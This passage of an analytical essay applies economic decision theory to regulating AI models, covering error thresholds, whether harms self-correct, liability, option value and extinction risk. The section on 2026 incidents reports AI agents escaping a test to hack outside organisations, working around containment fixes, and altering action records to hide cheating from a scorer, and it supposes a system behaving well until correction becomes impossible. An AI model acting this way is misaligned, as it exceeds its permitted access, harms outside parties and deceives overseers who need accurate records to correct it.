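Officials who make these decisions are blamed for their mistakes but don't suffer the harm themselves, and the public blames them more for allowing something dangerous than for blocking something useful. Reporters can name the people killed by a dangerous drug the FDA approved, but the people who die because it blocked a good one are hard to identify, and they lie in what FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours markets, likewise argues that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious.

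This effect could be strong. If two errors do society equal harm, but the official feels all the harm of a wrongful permission and only a tenth of the harm of a wrongful ban, the threshold formula gives the official a personal threshold of 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

This should happen mostly where a product stays off the market until an official approves it and nobody knows who would have benefited. Neither condition always holds. People with a fatal disease know that they need a new drug, and Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA's public meetings with patients revealed a gap between the risks acceptable to patients and to the agency. In 2020 everyone could see the harm from delay in the daily count of Covid-19 deaths. The FDA authorised vaccines unusually fast, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that this had unprecedented net benefits.

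With the 737 MAX, the pressure ran the other way, toward inaction. In December 2018, grounding Boeing's best-selling aircraft would have cost the company money, while the passengers who would die in a second crash could not yet be identified. The MAX was already in service, so the FAA could let it keep flying without making a new decision. The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. An audit quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* found that Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on the FAA's behalf were not "adequately independent" of Boeing. The House committee's staff went further and alleged regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the industry it was supposed to oversee.

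Regulators are therefore likely to be too cautious about new products whose beneficiaries are unknown, and too lax about established products whose makers are powerful, at least until the first disaster. But we can't tell from incentives alone that a particular decision was wrong. We have to compare the threshold the regulator applied with the one that the harms from each error would justify, as Isakov and colleagues did.

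### From drugs and aircraft to AI models

The authority that saw three bad runs out of two hundred could make the same comparison by publishing its estimates of the harm from each error for each kind of danger. It could then set a lower threshold for halting a model that might help someone attack a water utility than for halting one that sometimes gives poor legal advice. Critics could dispute the estimates, as they can dispute the figure used for the severity of pancreatic cancer.

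It should also check the assumptions about people behind its error rate, as the FAA failed to do with pilots. Someone determined to attack the utility can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, which looks low if each user makes one request, a hundred attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous plan.

Acting quickly matters as much for AI as for aircraft. If a model is already in use and the risk is high, each day spent waiting for better evidence prolongs people's exposure to that risk, and a short halt may do far less harm than it prevents. The vaccine pause was easier to keep short because expert advisers met the day after it began and again nine days later.

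The numbers used in drug approval would be much harder to produce for AI. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 50% chance that a drug works, even though the FDA has records of many earlier drugs. An AI authority would have only a few frontier models to learn from, and the next one might behave differently from all of them. Two hundred runs of one model also aren't equivalent to two hundred patients, because patients respond more or less independently, while a single flaw in a model can affect every copy at once.

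Losses in medicine and aviation also come in limited amounts. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. The clots affected individual patients, so the authorities could pause vaccination after six cases in nearly seven million doses. Both regulators could learn from early harm because it was small compared with the harm still to come. An AI authority that waits for early harm before acting is assuming that this harm will be similarly small.

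## Would the harm from a wrongly permitted AI system correct itself?

If an authority lets a dangerous AI model go ahead, something else has to limit the damage. Easterbrook expected competitors to do this when a court wrongly tolerates a practice that raises a price from $10 to $11. That repair depends on five conditions:

- Someone notices the harm. The extra dollar is on the bill.
- The harm falls on people who can respond. Those who pay the extra dollar are also the ones who can buy elsewhere.
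- Someone profits by removing it. A newcomer with costs of $10 earns 80 cents a unit by charging $10.80.
- People can undo it. The price comes back down, and a court can order refunds.
- The correction comes before the worst of the harm. An overcharge does about the same damage every year, so ending it after eight years, the average life of a convicted cartel, still prevents everything that would have followed.

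Real markets don't always meet these conditions, but the harm at least stays roughly the same size while everyone waits.

AI can do harm in several ways. A defective product can fail the customer who uses it. A customer can misuse a product that works well. A system can act against outsiders without anyone telling it to. And people could lose control of a system and be unable to stop or change it. The five conditions hold to very different degrees across these cases.

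| | Defective product | Misuse by a customer | Autonomous action against outsiders | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone notice? | Usually | Often, but may not trace it to the model | Sometimes only months later | Perhaps too late |
| Can the victims respond? | Yes, by switching | Partly, by defending themselves | Partly, if they know | No |
| Does someone profit by removing it? | Yes, competitors | Security firms do | Security firms do, the developer only weakly | Nobody who could still act |
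| Can people undo it? | Mostly | Money losses often, deaths never | Mostly, so far | No, by definition |
| Does correction come before the worst? | Usually | Depends on the attack | So far, but after the attack itself | No |

### Customers and their victims

Defective products come closest to Easterbrook's case. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a developer who fixed this would gain a large advantage, because unreliability keeps businesses from using AI for important work. Users can also protect themselves before a better product arrives. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned its answers because they looked reliable but were often wrong.

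That example comes from *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023), in which the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that markets are unlikely to deal with rare, very large harms from AI. Kolt also shows how self-correction can fail for an ordinary product. Suppose a programmer uses an AI tool that writes code with a security hole in it. The users of the finished software suffer most, though they didn't choose the tool. They may be unable to trace their losses to it, and a court may hold the programmer responsible instead. If the hole costs a million people $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover $20. The programmer could demand a safer tool, but often can't tell which tools are safe and so won't pay extra for one.

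When someone misuses a model, the customer and the victim are different people. A person who uses a model to plan an attack on a water utility gets what they want from it, so a competitor can't win their business by offering a model that refuses. The residents who lose their water can't restore it by switching to a different chatbot.

Some correction still happens, because security companies earn money by selling defences, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can spot misuse and close the account. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had found people trying to use its models to develop weapons, spy on governments and commit cybercrime. This kind of correction works best against repeated fraud, because later targets can learn from earlier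 ones, but it does little about a single attack that kills people.

A lasting loss of control would not correct itself, because the harm consists in people losing the ability to correct the system. Nobody has seen this happen, and many people doubt that it will. Those doubts lower p, the probability that the model is harmful, but they give no reason to expect that the harm would go away if it occurred.

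### When competitors copy the harm

Competitors undercut a monopolist, but if an AI developer profits by cutting corners on safety, its competitors may do the same. Kolt describes this as a race to the bottom, in which cautious companies fall behind those most willing to take risks.

An example with invented figures shows how that could happen. Two developers are each about to release a model, and proper testing takes three months. If both test, or both skip the tests, they split the market and earn $1 billion each. If only one skips, it gets to market first and earns $1.5 billion, while the other earns $0.5 billion. Skipping the tests causes an expected $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and the developer expects to pay $200 million of that in damages.

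| | The other developer tests | The other developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| You test | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| You skip | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

Skipping testing earns each developer more whatever the other does, so both skip. Each earns $0.8 billion, less than if both had tested, while outsiders suffer $2 billion of expected harm. A third developer that joined this market would have the same reason to skip. Competition spreads the harm here because each firm responds to what earns money.

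The result depends on who bears the loss. If customers bore the whole $1 billion and knew it, they would avoid the untested model, and developers would compete to test more. Trout likewise argues that competition should lead developers to spend heavily on preventing frequent accidents that annoy customers, but that work on rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures researchers' opinions, and a cost-benefit analysis might reach a different conclusion.

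Something similar can happen inside a developer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found it had sometimes rewarded models during training after they got round the limits of their tasks. Rewards make the behaviour that earned them more likely, so this training taught the models to get round limits more often.

### Copies that nobody can recall

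Correction also depends on whether the developer still has sole control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. While a company keeps the weights on its own machines, it can change the model for everyone overnight or switch it off. Once it publishes them, it can no longer do either to the copies people have downloaded. A halt order could stop the company from offering further downloads but would not affect the copies already on other people's computers, many of them in other countries.

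Publishing a model's weights can also help correct errors, because outside researchers can examine the model, may find its flaws sooner, and can build defences. But a repaired version helps only the people who install it, and a criminal who relies on the flaw will keep the old copy.

The authority should expect harm from a model with published weights to correct itself much less than harm from the same model offered only through a company's own service, especially when the danger is misuse. If the authority allows a three-month trial of the service and finds a problem, it can end the trial, which it can't do once the weights are published.

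### A race between correction and disaster

Earlier, the cost of a slow correction was L / (r + λ), where λ is the yearly rate at which corrections arrive. That formula assumed a steady loss. Now suppose the model could also cause a disaster, which arrives at a yearly rate κ. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+κ)t). Adding up the chances that correction arrives first at each moment gives

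P(correction comes first) = ∫₀^∞ λ e^(−(λ+κ)t) dt = λ / (λ + κ)

If a correction takes two years on average and a disaster takes six months, then λ is 0.5 per year and κ is 2 per year, and the probability that correction comes first is 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, corrections would have to take about 20 days on average.

In an ordinary monopoly case κ is practically zero, so the formula gives 100 per cent however slow the correction is. Easterbrook therefore had to count the losses from waiting, but he didn't have to ask whether anyone could still make the correction later.

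The 20 per cent chance that correction comes before disaster applies only if the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the test results gave an 11 per cent chance that it was. Multiplying that by the 80 per cent chance that disaster comes first gives an overall chance of disaster of about 9 per cent.

Copying also lowers the chance that correction comes before disaster. Suppose one unsafe system would cause a disaster once in ten years on average, and correction still takes two years on average. Correction then comes first 83 per cent of the time. If competitors build similar systems until there are five, the first disaster comes after two years on average, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. With twenty systems it is 20 per cent, even on the generous assumption that a single correction would fix them all. New competitors therefore raise κ, the rate of disaster, whereas in antitrust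 they raise λ, the rate of correction.

Neither rate is likely to stay constant. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* why κ may rise quickly. Many applications depend on the same few models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. Damage can also pass between networks, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the outage causes more power cuts. They compare early regulation to a pandemic lockdown, which does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. A later lockdown may rest on much better evidence but achieve very little. Kolt and colleagues also expect less severe risks from AI systems with few connections, so harm from a model that only sorts a museum's photographs should be much more likely to correct itself than harm from one that runs a power station.

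### Can liability, insurance or reputation do the work?

Liability for damages might correct the harm when competition won't. In the example of the two developers, each expected to pay only $200 million of the $1 billion of harm it caused. If each had to pay all of it, skipping the tests would earn at most $500 million, and testing would be more profitable whatever the other developer did. Liability can lead developers to test before anyone gets hurt, so slow courts matter less than they seem to, as long as developers expect to pay eventually.

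Courts must be able to hold someone responsible for the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from using the defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim must still discover the harm and show which system caused it.

Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a $200 billion disaster. Society's expected loss is $2 billion a year, but the developer's is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society $1 billion a year but the developer only $50 million, so the developer won't buy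 it.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which developers a sudden $20 billion bill would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Based on figures from mid-2025, several startups probably couldn't, though the largest have grown enormously since then. Trout had expected developers' inability to pay to be the main problem, and was surprised to find that the race for market share seemed to matter more. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI probably wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

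Trout chose the $20 billion figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers appear able to cover for one company, not as an estimate of how bad a disaster could be. No developer could pay the full damages from a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, and if a disaster destroyed the courts, no one could sue. Liability therefore works well up to some size of harm, but beyond that, a worse disaster would not increase what the developer has to pay.

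Insurance could in theory help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents may inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices, or refuse cover until the developer improves its safeguards. But insurance may also increase the harm, since a developer that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to be careful. Trout collects examples of both effects.

Neither effect applies to catastrophes yet, because little insurance covers them. Insurers probably cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, although they are adding more exclusions. But Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion could easily apply to an attack on a water utility. Trout thinks that a specialised insurer covering a few large developers could do a lot of good, but that it is unlikely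 to appear unless the government makes catastrophe insurance compulsory, so the correction would probably have to begin with government intervention.

Concern for reputation leaves a similar gap. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals loses business if it looks careless, so it has good reason to prevent failures that customers would hear about. But a catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. If an accident cost five equal developers $50 billion in total, the one that caused it would lose only $10 billion, so each would do too little to prevent it. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to keep quiet about a failure, which stops others from correcting it.

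### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a very hard test of hacking skill at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on the test. Hundreds of agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

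OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the security team closed one route the agents had used and restarted the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents found other ways to do the same things within days. The people in charge of the fix had not understood what the agents were doing with one another.

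Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the worst of it. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI found out from Hugging Face, while OpenAI credits an alarm from its own monitoring. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate. On either account, the correction came too late to prevent the attack.

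OpenAI took public responsibility the next day. It locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed some training, tightened the isolation of its tests and spent more on monitoring. It also gave records to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own analysis. Axios reported in late August that OpenAI was still holding back its next major model while it reviewed its safety practices.

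The disclosure also led other companies to look for similar incidents. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations without permission, after a mistake left a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet. Anthropic told the organisations and promised closer monitoring. Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its models. This is the best evidence for self-correction in the episode, because one company's admission led others to find harm that no regulator had found.

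Anthropic's review also gives reason to doubt that the harm would correct itself. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, dates the earliest incidents to April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In one incident, an outside website's automatic defences removed the cause after about an hour, by which time it had affected 15 systems. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a random check of a thousand runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them.

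It is also unclear how much harm has come to light. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer faces, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuits show liability at work, though not quite as the theory describes. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group, rather than the company OpenAI's agents had attacked, sued OpenAI in September. OpenAI says the case has no merit. California wants a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, a trivial sum for a company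 of OpenAI's size, but it could count far more violations. The European Commission may open investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Penalties like these give developers a reason to prevent failures, but also a reason not to disclose them unless the law treats concealment much more harshly than disclosure.

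All of these systems were still in testing, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. An authority that examined models only just before release would have had no chance to intervene. The wrongful inaction would have been letting the developer train and test the model.

### Small failures as warnings

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The best argument for expecting AI harms to correct themselves is that developers, customers and governments will get many such warnings from minor failures before a catastrophe, and will have time to act. AI systems improve in steps, so a system that can do a little damage should appear before one that can do a great deal. Small accidents are also more common than large ones in most fields. If this is right, an authority that halts models because of what they might do is giving up their benefits to avoid a danger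 that minor failures would have revealed in time.

The events of 2026 fit this argument in several ways. The agents did limited damage, people found out, and developers changed their practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, also caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during its own tests. Newer models may also behave better. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this, because the three cases were separate and were not designed as an experiment.

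The race formula shows how much depends on what people do with a warning. Suppose small failures arrive k times as often as disasters, and each leads, with probability f, to a repair that also removes the risk of disaster. Corrections then arrive at the rate λ = f × k × κ, and the chance that one comes first is

fk / (fk + 1)

If small failures are ten times as common as disasters and every one leads to a full repair, the chance of a repair before the first disaster is 91 per cent. That chance falls to 67 per cent if only one small failure in five leads to a full repair, and to 33 per cent if only one in twenty does.

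The 91 per cent figure assumes that repairs take no time. If disasters arrive every six months on average and a repair takes two months, the figure falls to 65 per cent, because a disaster may strike during the repair. For comparison, OpenAI stopped its tests in July, slightly less than two months after first seeing the behaviour in May.

The repair in early July shows how f can be small even when competent people respond. The security team fixed the software fault it could see but not the cause, which was that the models kept looking for ways around their limits. A developer that repairs each symptom in turn will have a long record of successful repairs, but the risk of disaster may be as high as before.

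The argument also holds only if small and large failures have the same cause. A model that gives bad advice to thousands of people provides plenty of warning about bad advice, but none about whether it would help an expert build a weapon. The argument further depends on the system not hiding its failures. METR and Redwood Research found that many agents had worked to conceal their cheating from the test's automatic scorer, partly by altering records of their actions. They were trying to get a better score, not to escape human control, and investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents had done. Still, a more capable system that wanted to avoid correction would have reason to behave well until correction was no longer possible. For that kind of harm, k could be close to zero.

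Finally, someone has to be willing to act on the warning while competitors carry on. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight models, to reach comparable abilities soon. A developer that pauses to fix its system may lose customers to one that has not yet had a public failure.

For the authority deciding about the water utility, the three bad runs out of two hundred are already a small failure that warns of a larger one. If it allows the release because later failures will give warning, it needs a reason to think it would act on those when it didn't act on this one. It may have one, because its two engineers disagree about whether the plans would have worked, and a real attack would settle the question. But that attack would put the people who depend on the utility for water at risk.

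## How should the sum be done when one error is irreversible and its probability unknown?

The threshold formula treats the authority's choice as final and assumes that somebody can supply the probability of harm. But an authority can often wait and learn more before it decides. And when the possible harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, people may not agree even roughly on its probability.

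Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied the value of waiting, using the development of wild land as their example. Developers who leave a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore it once they have built. Arrow and Fisher concluded that even a planner who is not averse to risk should subtract the value of the lost option from the benefits of building.

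### What waiting is worth

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is harmful. The probability of harm is 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that the authority reached after its three bad runs. If the authority waits, it will find out whether the model is safe, but by then a safe release will be worth only 8.

- Release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
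- Never release: 0
- Wait, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

If the authority had to choose between releasing the model now and banning it for good, it should release it. But if it can wait, it should, because waiting gives up 1.8 units of benefit on average and avoids an expected loss of 5 units.

The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If the authority could withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the loss to 5 units, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 units, which is 1.3 more than waiting.

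The threshold formula still works, but the cost of a false positive depends on whether the authority bans the model or delays it. Permanently banning a safe model costs 10, so the threshold for a ban is 10/(10 + 50), or about 17 per cent. Delaying a safe model costs only 2, so the threshold for a delay is 2/(2 + 50), or about 4 per cent. If the probability that the model is unsafe falls between those two figures, the authority should delay the model but not ban it.

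Waiting is worthwhile only if the authority learns something. Suppose it releases the model after the delay unless its studies have found the harm. Waiting is then worth 4, the same as releasing at once, if the studies catch 36 per cent of harmful models, but only 2.2 if they catch none. The authority must also be free to act on what it finds. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the business literature that a series of decisions contains a real option only if a meaningful decision remains at the end. A three-month halt has no option value if political pressure will force a release afterwards regardless of the results.

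Companies in a race may not have the option of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms competing to deploy a very powerful AI. If a disaster would hurt all of them equally, its severity doesn't affect when each firm chooses to deploy, because a firm that holds back suffers the same disaster when its rival goes first.

The prospect of learning more about a risk doesn't always favour caution. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) modelled a product whose damage builds up as people consume it. People can adjust their consumption later, when the science is better, which gives them a reason to worry less now. Whether they should consume less today depends on the details of their attitude to risk.

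### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The planner is risk-neutral and becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year without a disaster, however few sectors use it.

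One numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If the technology is disastrous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the affected sectors cannot stop using it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The least dangerous sectors should adopt it first. The last should adopt it after about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and after almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

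A technology that improves faster can take longer to spread, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a few years' delay loses little of the total when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it. The first sectors still switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18 on these figures, and only the riskier ones wait longer.

The example assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so little is lost by delaying at first. This matters less than the assumption that people learn just as much without using the technology. Even if the new technology were 25 per cent better from the start, the formula would only just allow the safest sectors to adopt it immediately.

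Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover AI's harms only by using it. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and laboratory tests can't reveal some effects of this kind. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless until millions of people change their behaviour in response to it. The model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

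The table applies Gans's set-up to the same payoffs as before. Full use for one period yields 10 if the AI is safe and −50 if it is harmful, and payoffs in the second period count 90 per cent as much as those in the first.

| Probability of harm | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and people can withdraw the AI | If use reveals harm but people can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
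| 15% | Full | Full | 57% |
| 18% | None | Full | 45% |
| 25% | None | Full | None |

When people can withdraw the AI, the chance to learn justifies a release that would otherwise look too risky. At 25 per cent, society expects to lose 5 units in the first period but gains more than that in the second by knowing whether to continue. When people can't withdraw it, a partial release is often best. An optimist who would have released the AI to everyone releases it to fewer people, while a moderate pessimist who would have released nothing tries it on a limited scale.

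Acemoglu and Lensman therefore disagree with Gans mainly about where information comes from, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Testers can ask an unreleased model to plan an attack on a water utility, but they can't learn in a laboratory how it will change schools over ten years. Learning from use works only if society can survive the first harm, because Gans's planner can't apply the lesson until the second period.

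*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that rises over time as far as the evidence allows. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. But the guarantee covers only the regulator's ignorance about the company, so the regulator still needs its own starting probability that the technology is dangerous.

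Time can also let safety researchers make a technology safer, but nobody knows how much they would achieve. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In the paper's scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control. That figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up.

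The lab could start by putting all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path some months late. Because its computing power would have grown in the meantime, development would take a smaller share than originally planned, and the lab could keep the rest on safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep both promises, and the regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

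### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Standard estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid risk imply that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The first year's risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gained, so people should use the AI. But the value of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

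How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, but the AI adds only 10 per cent, so nobody should start using it at either coefficient.

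A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI gives unlimited consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
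| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more of it. Longer lives don't lose their appeal in the same way, so people should accept a much larger risk of early death to get them.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) summarises a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At a coefficient of 2, both estimates are above the limit of 4.9 per cent that applies if AI brings only wealth, and far below the limit of 29 per cent that applies if it also halves the death rate. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

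*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds that a planner may prefer to give up AI that can do all human work if the extinction risk cannot be removed. That result reverses only if well-being can grow without limit as consumption rises. The 2023 model has a single gamble with fixed odds. But if safety research can improve the odds, as in Gan's scenario, taking an acceptable gamble today may still be worse than waiting two years to take it.

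### When nobody can supply the probability

All these models start from a probability that somebody chose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check them against. The precautionary principle is meant for situations like this, but people use the name for very different rules.

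In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments endorsed a weak version of the precautionary principle, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Almost anyone can accept it, because it leaves open how much protection is worth its cost. Strong versions forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. This amounts to intervening whenever the probability of harm exceeds a threshold close to zero, which would stop almost every new technology.

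Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because the harm would be so large and experts generally agree that the risk is above zero. This is a good reason to investigate, but a risk above zero might be 20 per cent or one in a billion. A state that knows only that the risk is above zero can't tell whether to fund more tests or close the industry.

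The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong version and proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators would consider the size and likelihood of the harm, and would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance. They would also count the costs and dangers of the precaution. Where regulators can't assign probabilities, Sunstein would sometimes let them use maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

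Maximin gives a poor answer in the example above. The worst result of releasing now is −50, while the worst result of either waiting or a permanent ban is 0. Maximin therefore ranks a short delay and a ban equally, although the delay might yield 8 and the ban yields nothing. The authority could instead minimise its largest regret, the gap between what it gets and what it could have got had it known the truth. Releasing a harmful model brings a regret of 50, banning a safe one 10, and delaying a safe one 2, so the authority should wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this rule to divide a lab's computing power when nobody knows how well safety research works. The rule requires no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched danger the same weight as a likely one, so somebody still has to decide which dangers to include.

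The authority could also average the probabilities it considers possible. If it thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, it can use 10 per cent for a decision it must make today. Averaging works badly when the doubt is about how large the loss could be. Martin Weitzman (2009) showed why in an article on climate change. When there is little data, an analyst can't rule out extreme outcomes, and the estimated probability may fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

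The table shows what each size of loss adds to the expected total under three assumptions. In every column, the chance of a loss of 10 is 10 per cent.

| Size of loss | If each tenfold larger loss is 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 8 |
| Total so far | 1.1 | 4 | 15 |

In the first column, larger losses soon stop mattering. In the other two, the total grows without limit as the analyst adds rows, so the result depends almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has seen. Ordinary testing can't show which column is right. A one-in-a-thousand event has an 82 per cent chance of never appearing in two hundred runs.

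William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. In particular, it loses its force if society can see a disaster coming and change course in time. This reply is strong for a slowly warming climate but would be much weaker for an AI system that could end human control before anyone understood what was happening.

### Does this prove too much?

If vast losses dominate the sum, a tiny probability of catastrophe could seem to justify any restriction. Someone could demand a ban on a new spreadsheet program by claiming it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world.

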